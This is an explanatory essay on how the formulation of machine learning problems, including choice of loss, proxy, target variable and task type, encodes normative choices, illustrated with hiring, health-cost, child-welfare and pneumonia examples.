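# How Problem Formulation in Machine Learning Encodes Normative Choices

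## What a problem formulation consists of

Problem formulation in machine learning is the translation of a practical goal into terms a computer can learn from: inputs, a type of task, an output and a training signal. A hospital may want to find the patients who most need extra care, or an employer may want to hire good staff, but neither goal is a machine learning problem until someone decides what the system will predict, what form its answers can take and how much each kind of mistake counts. Many of these decisions are normative choices, meaning that they depend on a judgement about what matters or what ought to be done, even when the people making them regard the work as purely technical.

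The mechanics are easiest to see in supervised learning, where a developer gives a computer many past cases together with the answer recorded for each. Take the employer. The *input*, written x, is a job application turned into data: qualifications, years of experience, perhaps the text of a cover letter. The *output space* is the set of all answers the system is able to give, which might be "interview" and "reject", or any sum of money from zero upwards. The *loss function* is the formula that says how bad each error is during training. It compares the model's answer f(x) with the recorded answer y and returns a penalty ℓ. Training then means searching a large family of functions f for one that makes the average penalty over the n past cases small:

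average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This formula does not include the employer's goal. Training produces a model that predicts whatever y records, whether that is last year's sales or the ratings managers gave their staff, and the same calculation works for either.

The choice of loss function, which sets the penalty for each prediction error, can change who gets hired. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three past hires with one kind of application went on to sell goods worth $100,000, $200,000 and $600,000, while three with another kind sold $240,000, $250,000 and $260,000. If the loss squares each error, the model predicts the average for each kind of applicant, which is $300,000 for the first and $250,000 for the second. If the loss uses the absolute size of each error, the model predicts the median instead, which is $200,000 for the first and $250,000 for the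 second. Switching from squared to absolute error therefore leads an employer who hires on predicted sales to prefer the second, steadier kind of applicant, although the data haven't changed. Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, complained that analysts often use the default criterion without asking whether it fits their problem.

### The task, the output and the training signal

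*AI Thinking* (Newman-Griffis, 2024), a framework for people who use AI in their own fields, divides a formulation into three elements. The *task* is the general job, such as image classification or speech recognition, and choosing it determines which methods are available. The *output* may be a single label, several numerical scores or a stretch of text, and its form limits what users can learn from the system. The *training signal* includes whatever marks an outcome as desired or undesired, such as recorded answers, and the loss function, which penalises errors. For a chatbot, the input is text, the output can be nearly any text, and part of the training signal usually comes from people or other models comparing answers.

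A handful of task types cover most systems. In the employer's case they would look like this:

- Classification puts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "interview" or "reject".
- Regression predicts a number, such as first-year sales.
- Ranking puts items in order, here from the most to the least promising applicant.
- Matching pairs items from two sets, such as applicants and vacancies.
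- Sequence labelling gives a label to each element of a sequence, for instance marking the words in a CV that name a former employer.
- Generation produces new content, such as a written assessment of the applicant.

Each type carries assumptions (classification, for one, assumes that the categories cover everybody), and a single goal can usually take several of these forms.

Newman-Griffis describes a hypothetical health system that wants help deciding which patients should have priority for organ transplants. In one version, the model gives each patient a single score based on a simulation of their health after the operation, and the designers judge the model by how closely it reproduces past transplant decisions. In the other, the model predicts several separate health outcomes, which are combined by a visible, adjustable formula, and factors that clinicians already handle by clear rules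 stay outside the model. The separate outcomes let a doctor who disagrees with the result see where the disagreement lies, which a single score does not.

In the hypothetical case, the second design also reduces racial and geographic disparities, but that doesn't show it would do so in a real hospital. The case still shows that two designs with the same goal can formulate the problem differently. Judging a model by how closely it matches past decisions implicitly makes those decisions the standard for a good model, whatever their flaws.

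### Construct, proxy and target variable

Much of the difficulty lies in the recorded answer y. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe an employer who wants to hire "good" employees. Being a good employee is a *construct*, something people care about but cannot observe directly. The employer might want someone who is personable with customers, but that is hard to define and harder to measure. The employer already has sales figures, so it uses sales as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the construct. Sales also become the *target variable*, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict, so the employer now treats the person with the highest predicted sales as the good employee.

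Here, "proxy" and "target variable" refer to the same column in a spreadsheet, but they mean different things. A quantity is a target variable because the model is trained to predict it, and a proxy because it stands in for something else the employer wants. An employer who cared only about sales would have the same target variable but no proxy, so determining whether a proxy is present requires knowing what the system is for, not just inspecting the code.

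A proxy can be a poor measure of what it stands for without the test results showing it. Passi and Barocas give the example of arrests, which developers of policing systems often use as a proxy for crime, although arrests reflect crime in a racially skewed way. The developers normally take their test cases from the same records as their training cases. If both contain the same distortion, test accuracy measures how well the model predicts arrests, and it can be high even if arrests are a poor measure of crime.

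People with technical training miss the distinction fairly easily. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) reports a classroom exercise with 37 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one machine learning course. After a lecture of about 45 minutes on how design choices can cause harm, the students worked in small teams to specify a prediction task. Some members of the team on organ transplants described their task as deciding who *should* receive an organ, while others described it as predicting whether a patient *would* receive one at a given hospital. Hospital records can be used to answer the "would" question, but answering the "should" question requires a view about what makes an allocation right, which records of past decisions don't contain. One class at one university is little evidence of how common the confusion is among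 working developers, but it does show that people can still have it after taking a machine learning course.

Choosing a proxy does not finish the job either, because the same proxy can support opposite conclusions depending on how one writes it down. Hand imagines an English and a French researcher who compare the fuel efficiency of two types of car, with two cars of each type:

| | Type 1 cars | Type 1 average | Type 2 cars | Type 2 average |
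|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per gallon | 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 2 and 2 | 2.0 |
| Gallons per mile | 1 and 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

The English researcher, who wants many miles per gallon, concludes that type 1 is better, while the French researcher, who wants few gallons per mile, concludes that type 2 is better. Both calculations are correct, but they give different rankings because the average of a set of reciprocals differs from the reciprocal of the average. Hand resolves the disagreement by considering what the measure is for. Drivers mostly want to know how much fuel a given journey will take, which favours gallons per mile. Someone stranded with a fixed amount of fuel would have reason to prefer miles per gallon.

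### Three senses of bias

Discussions of these problems often use the word "bias", which has at least three relevant meanings. One is the statistical meaning, systematic error. A model that predicts every applicant's sales $20,000 too low is biased in this sense even if it treats everyone alike. Another meaning, common in discrimination law and the press, is unfair treatment of groups, as when a model predicts men's sales correctly but women's $20,000 too low. That model is also statistically biased, because its error for women is systematic.

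*Epistemic bias* is a systematic limit or slant that the problem formulation creates in what a system can detect or report. Even if the employer's model predicted sales perfectly for both men and women, it would not show who trains new colleagues or treats customers honestly. More data of the same kind would not help. Whether the omission is harmful depends on what the employer needs to know.

Writers use the term loosely, and some use related terms for much the same thing. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) treats technical bias, which arises as a system takes shape in a particular setting, as an epistemological problem. *Modeling Bias in Machine Learning with Description Logics and Epistemic Modalities* (Petrolo and Kubyshkina) represents bias in formal logic and uses "epistemic" to refer to the agents' states of knowledge. *High Accuracy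 Is Not Enough* (Garzo and Palumbo, 2026) is the closest in wording, as its subtitle places epistemic bias in the formulation of machine learning tasks.

The concept closest to epistemic bias is probably the "target specification bias" that Tal (2023) describes in healthcare. It arises when the way developers measure the target variable doesn't match what decision makers mean by it. Tal attributes this mismatch to the fact that decision makers typically want to know about a counterfactual situation, while records describe the actual one. For example, a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient wants to know what would happen without treatment, but many of the patients in the records were treated. According to Tal, this bias persists independently of gaps in the data and existing health disparities, and it leads people to overestimate how accurate their predictions are. Epistemic bias is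 broader, because the type of task and the output space can impose limits even when the target variable is exactly right.

Not all of this "bias" need be bad. The review *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025) defines bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in the context. On that definition, many biases are harmless and some are necessary. A system with no asymmetries could not represent an asymmetric world or prefer a good outcome to a bad one. According to the review, a bias becomes unacceptable for one of three reasons: it makes some representation less accurate, it leads to unfair allocation, or it departs from a valid ideal of how to process information, such as the rules of probability.

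Epistemic bias does not quite fit that scheme. The model that predicts sales perfectly is accurate if it was meant to represent sales and inaccurate if it was meant to represent good employees, and the dispute is about which one it was meant to represent. Every formulation leaves something out, so calling one epistemically biased is useful only if the critic also explains what is missing and who needed it.

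### How the idea developed

Concern with problem formulation is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky divided the field's problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction, while granting that no generally accepted theory of intelligence existed. Minsky's "Problems of formulation for artificial intelligence" appeared in an American Mathematical Society volume on mathematics and biology (AMS, 1962). Newman-Griffis cites this second paper as a sign of how early the subject arose, and describes a later shift from strict mathematical designs for planning problems towards looser, operational definitions of tasks.

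Statisticians had met the same difficulty with human clients. In his 1994 paper, read to the Royal Statistical Society in December 1993, Hand argued that much statistical work commits "errors of the third kind", which means giving the right answer to the wrong question. In one of his examples, which uses real figures from a psychiatric hospital, the share of patients who were male fell from 46.4% to 46.2% between 1970 and 1975. Yet it rose from 59.4% to 60.5% among patients under 65, and from 28.4% to 31.9% among older patients. The overall share fell because the age mix had shifted towards older patients, who were mostly women. So the answer is no if the question is whether the proportion of men rose overall, but yes if the question is whether it rose, on average, among patients of a given age. Hand thought that explaining the paradox mathematically was not enough, because the researcher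 still has to say which question was worth asking.

An article in the magazine Significance borrows the terms "big approximation" for the step from the real question to a statistical one, and "small approximation" for whatever shortcut is then needed to answer the statistical question. Most technical effort goes into the small approximation. The article also cites the statistician John Tukey's preference for a rough answer to the right question over an exact answer to the wrong one.

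In the 1990s the founders of knowledge discovery in databases, a forerunner of data science, tried to turn the whole path from question to result into a procedure. Passi and Barocas trace how this led to "process models", step-by-step guides written by people who feared that others would apply data mining blindly. The most widely adopted, the Cross Industry Standard Process for Data Mining (CRISP-DM), begins with "business understanding", in which the team learns the project's goals and turns them into a data mining problem definition. Passi and Barocas call this conversion "underspecified in the extreme". Practitioners often described it as an art, thereby conceding that the guides offered little instruction on it. The guides' writers also stressed going back and forth between steps, which shows they knew that a first formulation rarely survives. But they worried about projects that failed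 or misled the business, and seldom about the people those projects affected.

Around the end of the 2010s, Passi and Barocas, who spent six months observing a corporate data science team, argued that the fairness of a project often depends as much on how the team formulated the problem as on any property of the finished model. One of their examples is "financial-aid leveraging" at American universities. A university could give one needy student a full scholarship of $20,000, or it could split the money into four discounts of $5,000 for wealthier applicants who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of the four then pays the remaining $15,000 a year, and over four years the university takes in $240,000. To do this, it needs a model that predicts how each applicant will respond to a price.

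One critic blames the technology for encouraging people to ask such questions, while another blames the goal and points out that a university could have asked for the most diverse class that reaches a given graduation rate. Passi and Barocas think both diagnoses are incomplete because they leave out the stage at which staff decide what "student quality" means and how to weigh it against cost and diversity. That seems right, but a university that wants revenue above all else will probably reach an objectionable formulation however carefully its analysts deliberate.

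The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses this idea to criticize the habit of comparing a model's accuracy with that of human judges. The comparison assumes that the prediction task is the right one to solve, but in many cases the formulation is itself a matter of normative debate. Courts in the United States, for instance, may jail defendants for months before any verdict if they consider them high-risk. Comparing the accuracy of a model and a judge doesn't address whether a prediction should lead to jail at all.

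Black and colleagues sorted the literature on fairness in machine learning by the stage of development it addressed. They found that most of the work concentrated on statistical modelling, and they listed problem formulation among the understudied stages. They suspect that researchers neglect problem formulation because it offers too few opportunities for new quantitative results.

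## Choosing the quantity to predict

Before choosing what a model should predict, a team has to decide whether predicting individual people's futures is a good way to make the decision. A college, for example, could admit everyone with a high enough test score and at least one extracurricular activity. It could train a model to imitate its admissions officers. Or it could train a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admit those with the highest predictions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *predictive optimization* only for the third approach, in which machine learning predicts future outcomes for individuals and those predictions are used to make decisions about them.

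### Whether to predict individual outcomes

Wang and colleagues argue that anyone who uses such a system for consequential decisions should have to justify it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm one system at a time. Somebody chooses the outcome the system predicts and what happens to people with high scores, but they think the approach appeals to officials because it seems to take the politics out of a decision. Someone who writes eligibility rules by hand has to defend each rule, whereas a model tuned for accuracy appears to reflect patterns in the world.

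From 387 reports, articles and web pages, the team found 47 possible examples and picked eight consequential ones that were still in use. These systems predict crime before trial, child maltreatment, job performance, school dropout, loan repayment, suicide, medical risk and life insurance risk. The team checked each system against seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. If a student is likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, extra help at school will do little.
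- The target variable may not match the construct, as with arrests and crime.
- The people a system scores may differ from those in its training data. Lenders, for instance, only know who repaid among the people they lent to.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict. A simple model with two inputs did almost as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool for criminal courts that had access to 137.
- Errors fall unevenly on different groups, and when the groups have different underlying rates, no adjustment to the model can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness.
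- People can't easily contest a decision that rests on a complex model, and a proper appeals process uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.
- People adapt to the system. One proposal would have allocated donor kidneys by predicted years of life after the transplant, which gave patients less reason to look after their own kidneys while they were young.

The team found at least partial evidence for all 56 combinations of system and objection. In many cases, though, the evidence came from similar systems or from the team's own reasoning, which makes the result weaker than it sounds. Several objections also apply to the alternatives, since judges see the same skewed arrest records and people learn to game handwritten rules too. The objections make a good case against vendors' claims about accuracy, fairness and efficiency, but they don't establish that a human or a rulebook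 would do better.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue in *Prediction Policy Problems* that an important class of policy decisions requires a forecast but no knowledge of cause and effect. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Their main example is hip and knee replacement. Patients take months to recover, so someone who dies within a year gains little from the operation. Using records from Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, the researchers predicted which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

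Wang and colleagues object that this postpones nearly four useful operations for each futile one avoided. That ratio alone doesn't settle much, because each postponed operation goes to another patient who also needs one. Their other objection is harder to answer. The operation, unlike an umbrella, is supposed to change the patient's future, but the model predicts death, not how much each patient would gain from a new joint. Patients at the same risk of death can differ a lot in how much pain they are in and how much risk they would accept.

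Bail is a stronger example for defenders of prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied how American judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision depends on what the judge expects the defendant to do if released. The researchers found that following an algorithm's predictions could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail. A key problem seemed to be that judges treated noise as signal. So a critic of the algorithm can't assume that the existing decisions are sound.

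Kleinberg and colleagues could observe crimes only among defendants whom judges had released. A judge may also care about things the model doesn't predict, such as whether a defendant will lose a job while in jail. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on proxies in decision-making, uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for this gap between what people value and what a model targets. Predicting who will miss a court date also doesn't lead anyone to look for ways to help defendants attend, though Wang and colleagues cite research in which simple reminders reduced failures to appear.

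Grote and Buchholz raise a similar doubt about health policy. They accept that a model of doctors' decisions can help rule out misguided policies, but they find it unclear how such a model would lead to better public health measures, beyond giving doctors another tool. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) sensibly suggests handling the dispute by treating the introduction of a predictive system as a change of policy. Evaluators would then compare the system with the decisions the agency would make without it, and not just check its accuracy on old records.

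One alternative is to give priority to broad categories of people. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in the United States, officials could have ranked everyone by predicted risk of death. Instead they used groups such as health workers, older people and essential workers. Age partly reflected the risk of death, but Wang and colleagues point out that health workers went early partly because people thought they deserved it. The public could understand the categories and argue about them, and individuals had some idea of when their turn would come. Such categories are cruder than a model's predictions, and well-organised groups can lobby for priority. Wang and colleagues also suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard where officials can't tell in advance who will succeed.

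### Defining the construct

Once a team decides to build something, it needs a definition of the construct, and different definitions can produce very different systems. Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Definition drives design* with a hypothetical tool that helps government staff review evidence for disability benefits. They design it three times, using a different model of disability each time.

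The *medical model* treats disability as an attribute of a person, usually the result of a health condition or injury. Under the *social model*, disability arises from the interaction between a person and an environment, so a wheelchair user is more disabled in a building that has only stairs. The *relational model* adds relationships, community support and political power, and treats disability partly as a shared political identity. The three versions of the benefits tool would look like this:

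| Model | Records the tool analyses | What it looks for | What the assessor does with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Medical records, application forms, commissioned expert assessments | Descriptions of medical impairments | Matches the evidence to the criteria in the regulations |
| Social | Professional assessments of daily functioning, home and environmental sensors, medical records, applicants' own accounts | Barriers to work and daily life | Judges what further benefits the person needs to function in society |
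| Relational | Health and social services records, social work assessments, applicants' accounts of their support | Gaps in services, resources and support | Judges whether financial benefits are needed to fill the gaps |

Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe two people for whom the definitions conflict. One has a diagnosis of chronic pain but, with the right medication and support, has little difficulty in daily life. The other has severe arthritis and struggles wherever they have to move a lot, but has no diagnosis that meets the official criteria. A medical-model tool would find strong evidence of disability for the person with chronic pain and little for the person with arthritis, while a social-model tool would probably do the reverse. Both tools could work perfectly by their own standards. Better algorithms or more training data would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about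 what counts as disability.

Nobody has built these three tools, so the example doesn't show how real assessors would use them. A design team may also have less freedom than the table suggests. If the law defines eligibility by impairment, an assessor may not be able to act on evidence about stairs and bus routes. Newman-Griffis and colleagues note that public bodies often fall back on medical definitions, partly because their forms and procedures already contain them.

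Available data can also restrict the choice. If an agency records dropped kerbs near people's homes only after they start receiving benefits, a tool for assessing new applicants can't use that information. The team doesn't recommend any of the three models as sufficient, and it thinks a tool of this kind shouldn't decide eligibility by itself.

### Health costs as a proxy for health need

The best-known case of a poorly chosen target comes from American healthcare. Many health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find suitable patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, predictions and later outcomes for one widely used algorithm, which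 vendors normally keep private.

Such algorithms involve two substitutions. A health system wants to enrol the patients who will benefit most, and identifying them is a question about cause and effect. It assumes that these are the patients with the greatest need, so it asks for a prediction of need. The algorithm's maker then uses next year's medical costs as a proxy for need, because costs are easy to find in insurance claims and sicker people generally have higher costs.

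The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and it asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score R. If Y is some later outcome, the score is unbiased in their sense when

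E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

where E means the average and the vertical bar means "among people with". For costs, this was roughly true. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. For health, it was false. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same scores.

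The algorithm did not use race as an input. The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs each year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. Whatever the reasons, an accurate prediction of cost will underestimate the needs of patients on whom the system spends less.

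To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. They then looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores:

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
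| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting its own target, but the differences in performance were modest compared with the near doubling of the share of Black patients. A team that checked only predictive performance could easily have treated the three targets as interchangeable.

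People often quote a larger figure from the same study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of patients whom the hospital would automatically identify. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. It measures the disparity under that replacement rule, and no retrained model achieved that increase.

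Doctors corrected only a little of the problem, much less than changing the prediction target would have. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The maker and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the system. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

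Other work suggests that the problem extends well beyond one product. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019) found that care management models also inherited racial bias from nationally representative survey data. Obermeyer and co-authors later wrote in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that, in their experience, algorithms aimed at the wrong target are "far more common" than algorithms that aim at the right one but predict it poorly for underserved groups (quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021). Because they look for such problems, their experience may not reflect how common these problems are overall.

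Diagnosis has the same weakness as cost when used as a proxy. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) examines a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. Since people who rarely see a doctor are less likely to get a diagnosis, the model underestimates the risk of diabetes in every group. The error is largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

The *Playbook* advises developers to concentrate on the target and worry less about the inputs, on the grounds that a biased proxy will lead to biased results whatever the inputs are. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) complicates that advice. It reanalysed the health-cost data by training a simple and a complex model to predict future cost. The simple model found more high-need patients however many places the programme had, because the extra inputs had helped the complex model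 find people who were expensive without being especially sick. So leaving out some inputs can help if cost is the only target available. The developers of the original algorithm had better targets to choose from, because hospitals also record diagnoses and test results.

According to *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020), some developers predict cost because they want to reduce spending. In that case cost is not a proxy, and any objection has to be to the aim. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the maker's choice was reasonable up to a point, since care management programmes exist partly to save money. But they cite evidence that the programmes don't reduce costs overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations in health, so avoidable costs or chronic conditions are better things to predict, even for many managers who want to save money.

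### Decision dependency

A team can measure the right kind of outcome and still predict the wrong quantity. This happens when past decisions affected the outcomes recorded in the data, which is called *decision dependency*.

Suppose a child-welfare hotline receives 100 similar referrals. Sixty of the families receive services, and in 6 of those cases (10%) the child later comes to harm. The other forty receive nothing, and in 16 of those cases (40%) the child comes to harm. A model trained on these outcomes would give the next such referral a risk of 22%, because 22 of the 100 children came to harm. But the hotline worker is deciding whether to act, and wants to know the risk if nobody does, which on these figures is 40%.

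The error can change who gets help. Suppose that in a second type of referral, no family received services and 30% of the children came to harm. The model ranks these children as higher risk than the first group, at 30% against 22%. But the first group's rate is lower because services protected some of those children, and without services 40% of them would have come to harm.

Some notation makes the problem precise. Let X be what the worker knows about a referral, and let T be 1 if the family received services and 0 if it did not. Let Y be the recorded outcome, with 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. Each child also has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with services and Y(0) without them, but the records can contain only one of the two. A model trained in the usual way estimates E[Y | X], which is a mixture:

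E[Y | X] = P(T=1 | X) × E[Y | X, T=1] + P(T=0 | X) × E[Y | X, T=0]

= 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.22

The worker wants E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome if no family with these characteristics received services. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, a test of whether language models notice this problem when they write prediction code, set out the assumptions that allow an analyst to estimate it:

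- *Consistency* means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the decision that was actually made. If a family received no services, then Y = Y(0). Analysts also assume that services for one family don't affect the outcomes of others.
- *Conditional ignorability* means that, among referrals with the same X, the decision is unrelated to what would have happened without services. In other words, workers did not choose families for services on the basis of danger signs that are missing from the data.
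- *Overlap* means that every type of referral had some chance of receiving no services. Otherwise there would be no untreated cases from which to learn.

Under these assumptions,

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T=0] = E[Y | X, T=0] = 16/40 = 0.40

Ignorability justifies the first step because it makes the untreated families representative of all families with the same X, and consistency justifies the second. In practice, the analyst can train the model on untreated cases.

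Another method uses all 100 referrals but weights each untreated case by one divided by its chance of receiving no services. That chance is 0.4 here, so each untreated case counts 2.5 times, while treated cases get a weight of zero. The 16 untreated children who were harmed then count as 40 out of 100, which again gives 40%.

The 40% estimate depends heavily on ignorability. If workers heard something alarming in certain callers' voices and sent services to those families, perhaps 60% of those children would otherwise have come to harm. The true risk without services would then be 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.40, or 52%. The recorded data would be identical in both cases, so no test on them can distinguish 40% from 52%. An analyst has to find out how the workers made their decisions.

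Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, studied this problem with more than 30,000 hotline calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners decided whether to "screen in" each call, which means opening an investigation, and the outcome was another referral within six months. The researchers trained one model on all the recorded outcomes and another on only the calls that had been screened out. They consider ignorability plausible here because the records, with over 1,000 variables per call, contain most of what the screeners see, but they acknowledge that nobody can test it.

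Decision dependency distorts testing as well as training. In the invented example, a correct prediction of 40% looks like a serious overestimate when an evaluator compares it with the 22% in the records. Coston and colleagues therefore estimated each case's outcome without intervention and tested the models against those estimates. Their method is *doubly robust*, meaning that it combines an outcome model with the weights described above and gives the right answer if either of them is correct. For the average risk, the formula is

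estimate = average of [s + w × (Y − s)]

where s is the outcome model's prediction without services and w is the weight, which is zero for treated cases. Suppose that the outcome model wrongly predicts 35% for everyone. With the correct weight of 2.5, the 16 harmed children contribute 16 × 2.5 × 0.65 = 26 to the correction, and the 24 unharmed children contribute 24 × 2.5 × (−0.35) = −21. The total is 5 per 100 cases, which raises 35% to the correct 40%. If the weights are wrong but the outcome model correctly predicts 40%, the corrections cancel out and the answer stays at 40%. The method does not help if ignorability is false.

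On the Allegheny data, the model trained on all cases did better on the usual test against recorded outcomes, while the model trained on screened-out calls did better on the doubly robust test. To help decide which test to believe, Coston and colleagues looked at cases in which social workers later removed a child from home, presumably some of the most serious. At the county's existing screen-in rate of about half, the model trained on screened-out calls would have screened in 73% of these cases, compared with just over 50% for the model trained on all cases. This supports the model trained on screened-out calls, but removal is itself a decision by social workers, so the check partly measures agreement with their judgement. A new referral is also an imperfect proxy for harm, and correcting for past decisions doesn't fix that.

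Decision dependency can also make a fair model look unfair. Coston and colleagues imagine a school that tutors only boys, because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, and where every tutored pupil passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to produce more false alarms for boys, because some of the boys it flagged passed after being tutored. Adjusting the model to remove this apparent bias would mean lowering its estimates of risk for boys who needed the help. In their experiments, a standard method for making a model fairer by the usual measure sometimes made it less fair by a measure that accounted for past interventions.

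Risk without services is only one possible target. In the invented example, services reduce the risk from 40% to 10%, preventing 30 harms per 100 families. Another type of family might have a risk of 50% without services and 45% with them, so services would prevent only 5 harms per 100 families. An agency that prioritizes the children in most danger would help the second type first, while one that wants to prevent the most harm would start with the first type. Preventing the most harm requires estimating E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], with matching assumptions about the treated cases. Child-welfare agencies normally look for the riskiest cases, with good reason, but that is a decision about whom to help, which can't be derived from the data.

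### Target specification bias

Decision dependency is one source of Tal's target specification bias, in which the records don't measure exactly what decision makers mean by the target. Tal's main example is a 1995 project in which the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues developed models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital or treat as outpatients. Their neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86, which means that it gave a patient who died a higher score than a patient who survived 86% of the time.

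Another model, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The doctors said this was probably because they knew asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the prediction would have given asthmatics low priority for that care.

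Tal separates target specification bias from other errors in the labels, such as a clerk entering a positive test as negative or a test missing a disease. Better records or better tests can fix those errors. The deaths in the pneumonia data were recorded correctly, but they reflected the care that patients actually received, and the doctors wanted to compare patients as if all had received the same care. More data from the same hospital would have repeated the pattern, because the doctors would have gone on treating asthmatics differently.

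The bias can also affect diagnosis. Black patients in the United States tend to receive a skin cancer diagnosis at a later stage. A model that accurately predicts the diagnoses in the records will therefore miss some early cancers among Black patients, even if every biopsy result is right. A doctor wants to know which diagnosis the patient would receive after a timely and accurate examination.

Tal concludes that fairness and accuracy need not conflict. Raising the predicted risk for asthmatics makes the pneumonia model less accurate if accuracy means matching the records, but more accurate if it means predicting what would happen under equal care. The change also directs care to people who need it.

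Tal borrows this second meaning from the science of measurement. Physicists define the length of a second using a caesium atom free from all outside influences, a condition no laboratory can achieve. They estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal and include the uncertainty of the estimate in the clock's reported accuracy. Tal would like developers of medical models to do the same, but concedes that the methods for doing so are at an early stage. The comparison with clocks also makes the task look somewhat easier than it is, because physicists have precise theories of how temperature and magnetic fields affect an atom, while hospitals have nothing comparable for how doctors allocate care.

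Choosing a quantity to predict also means choosing the hypothetical situation it describes. Tal describes the pneumonia target as the risk of death if all patients received the same care. But the doctors were deciding between hospital and home, so the risk of death *if sent home* is arguably more useful. The two risks could differ considerably for a patient who does well on an ordinary ward but would deteriorate quickly at home. Patients, doctors and insurers may each prefer a different definition, and Tal recommends consulting all of them about what the prediction is for.

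Some of these quantities may be impossible to estimate from the records. If doctors had admitted every asthmatic with pneumonia, the records would have no outcomes for asthmatics sent home, and the overlap assumption would fail. An experiment could provide this data only by withholding care from people doctors believe are in danger. Coston and colleagues suggest excluding cases from the model when the decision is nearly certain, since the decision maker already knows what to do. For pneumonia, doctors would continue to admit asthmatics on medical grounds and use the model only for patients they are unsure about.

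## Choosing the type of task

A hospital that wants to predict deaths from pneumonia still has to decide what kind of answer the model should give. The model could sort patients into "admit" and "send home", estimate each patient's risk as a percentage, or rank patients from highest to lowest risk. Each of these task types rules out certain answers before the model has processed any data.

Formally, a task type is a mapping from inputs to permitted answers. Here X stands for the set of all possible inputs:

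| Task type | Mapping | What it takes for granted | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | X → {1, …, K} | Every case belongs to exactly one of K known classes | That a case fits no class, or fits two |
| Regression | X → the real numbers | Cases differ in amount along one scale | Differences in kind, or the point at which someone should act |
| Ranking | A set of n items → an ordering of them | Any two items are comparable | Whether any item is good enough |
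| Matching | Two sets A and B → a set of pairs (a, b) | Value depends on the pair | How good a is apart from any partner |
| Sequence labelling | (x₁, …, xₙ) → (y₁, …, yₙ), with each y from a fixed list of tags | The information sits in particular elements, and one tag for each is enough | Overlapping items, or facts that the text implies without stating |
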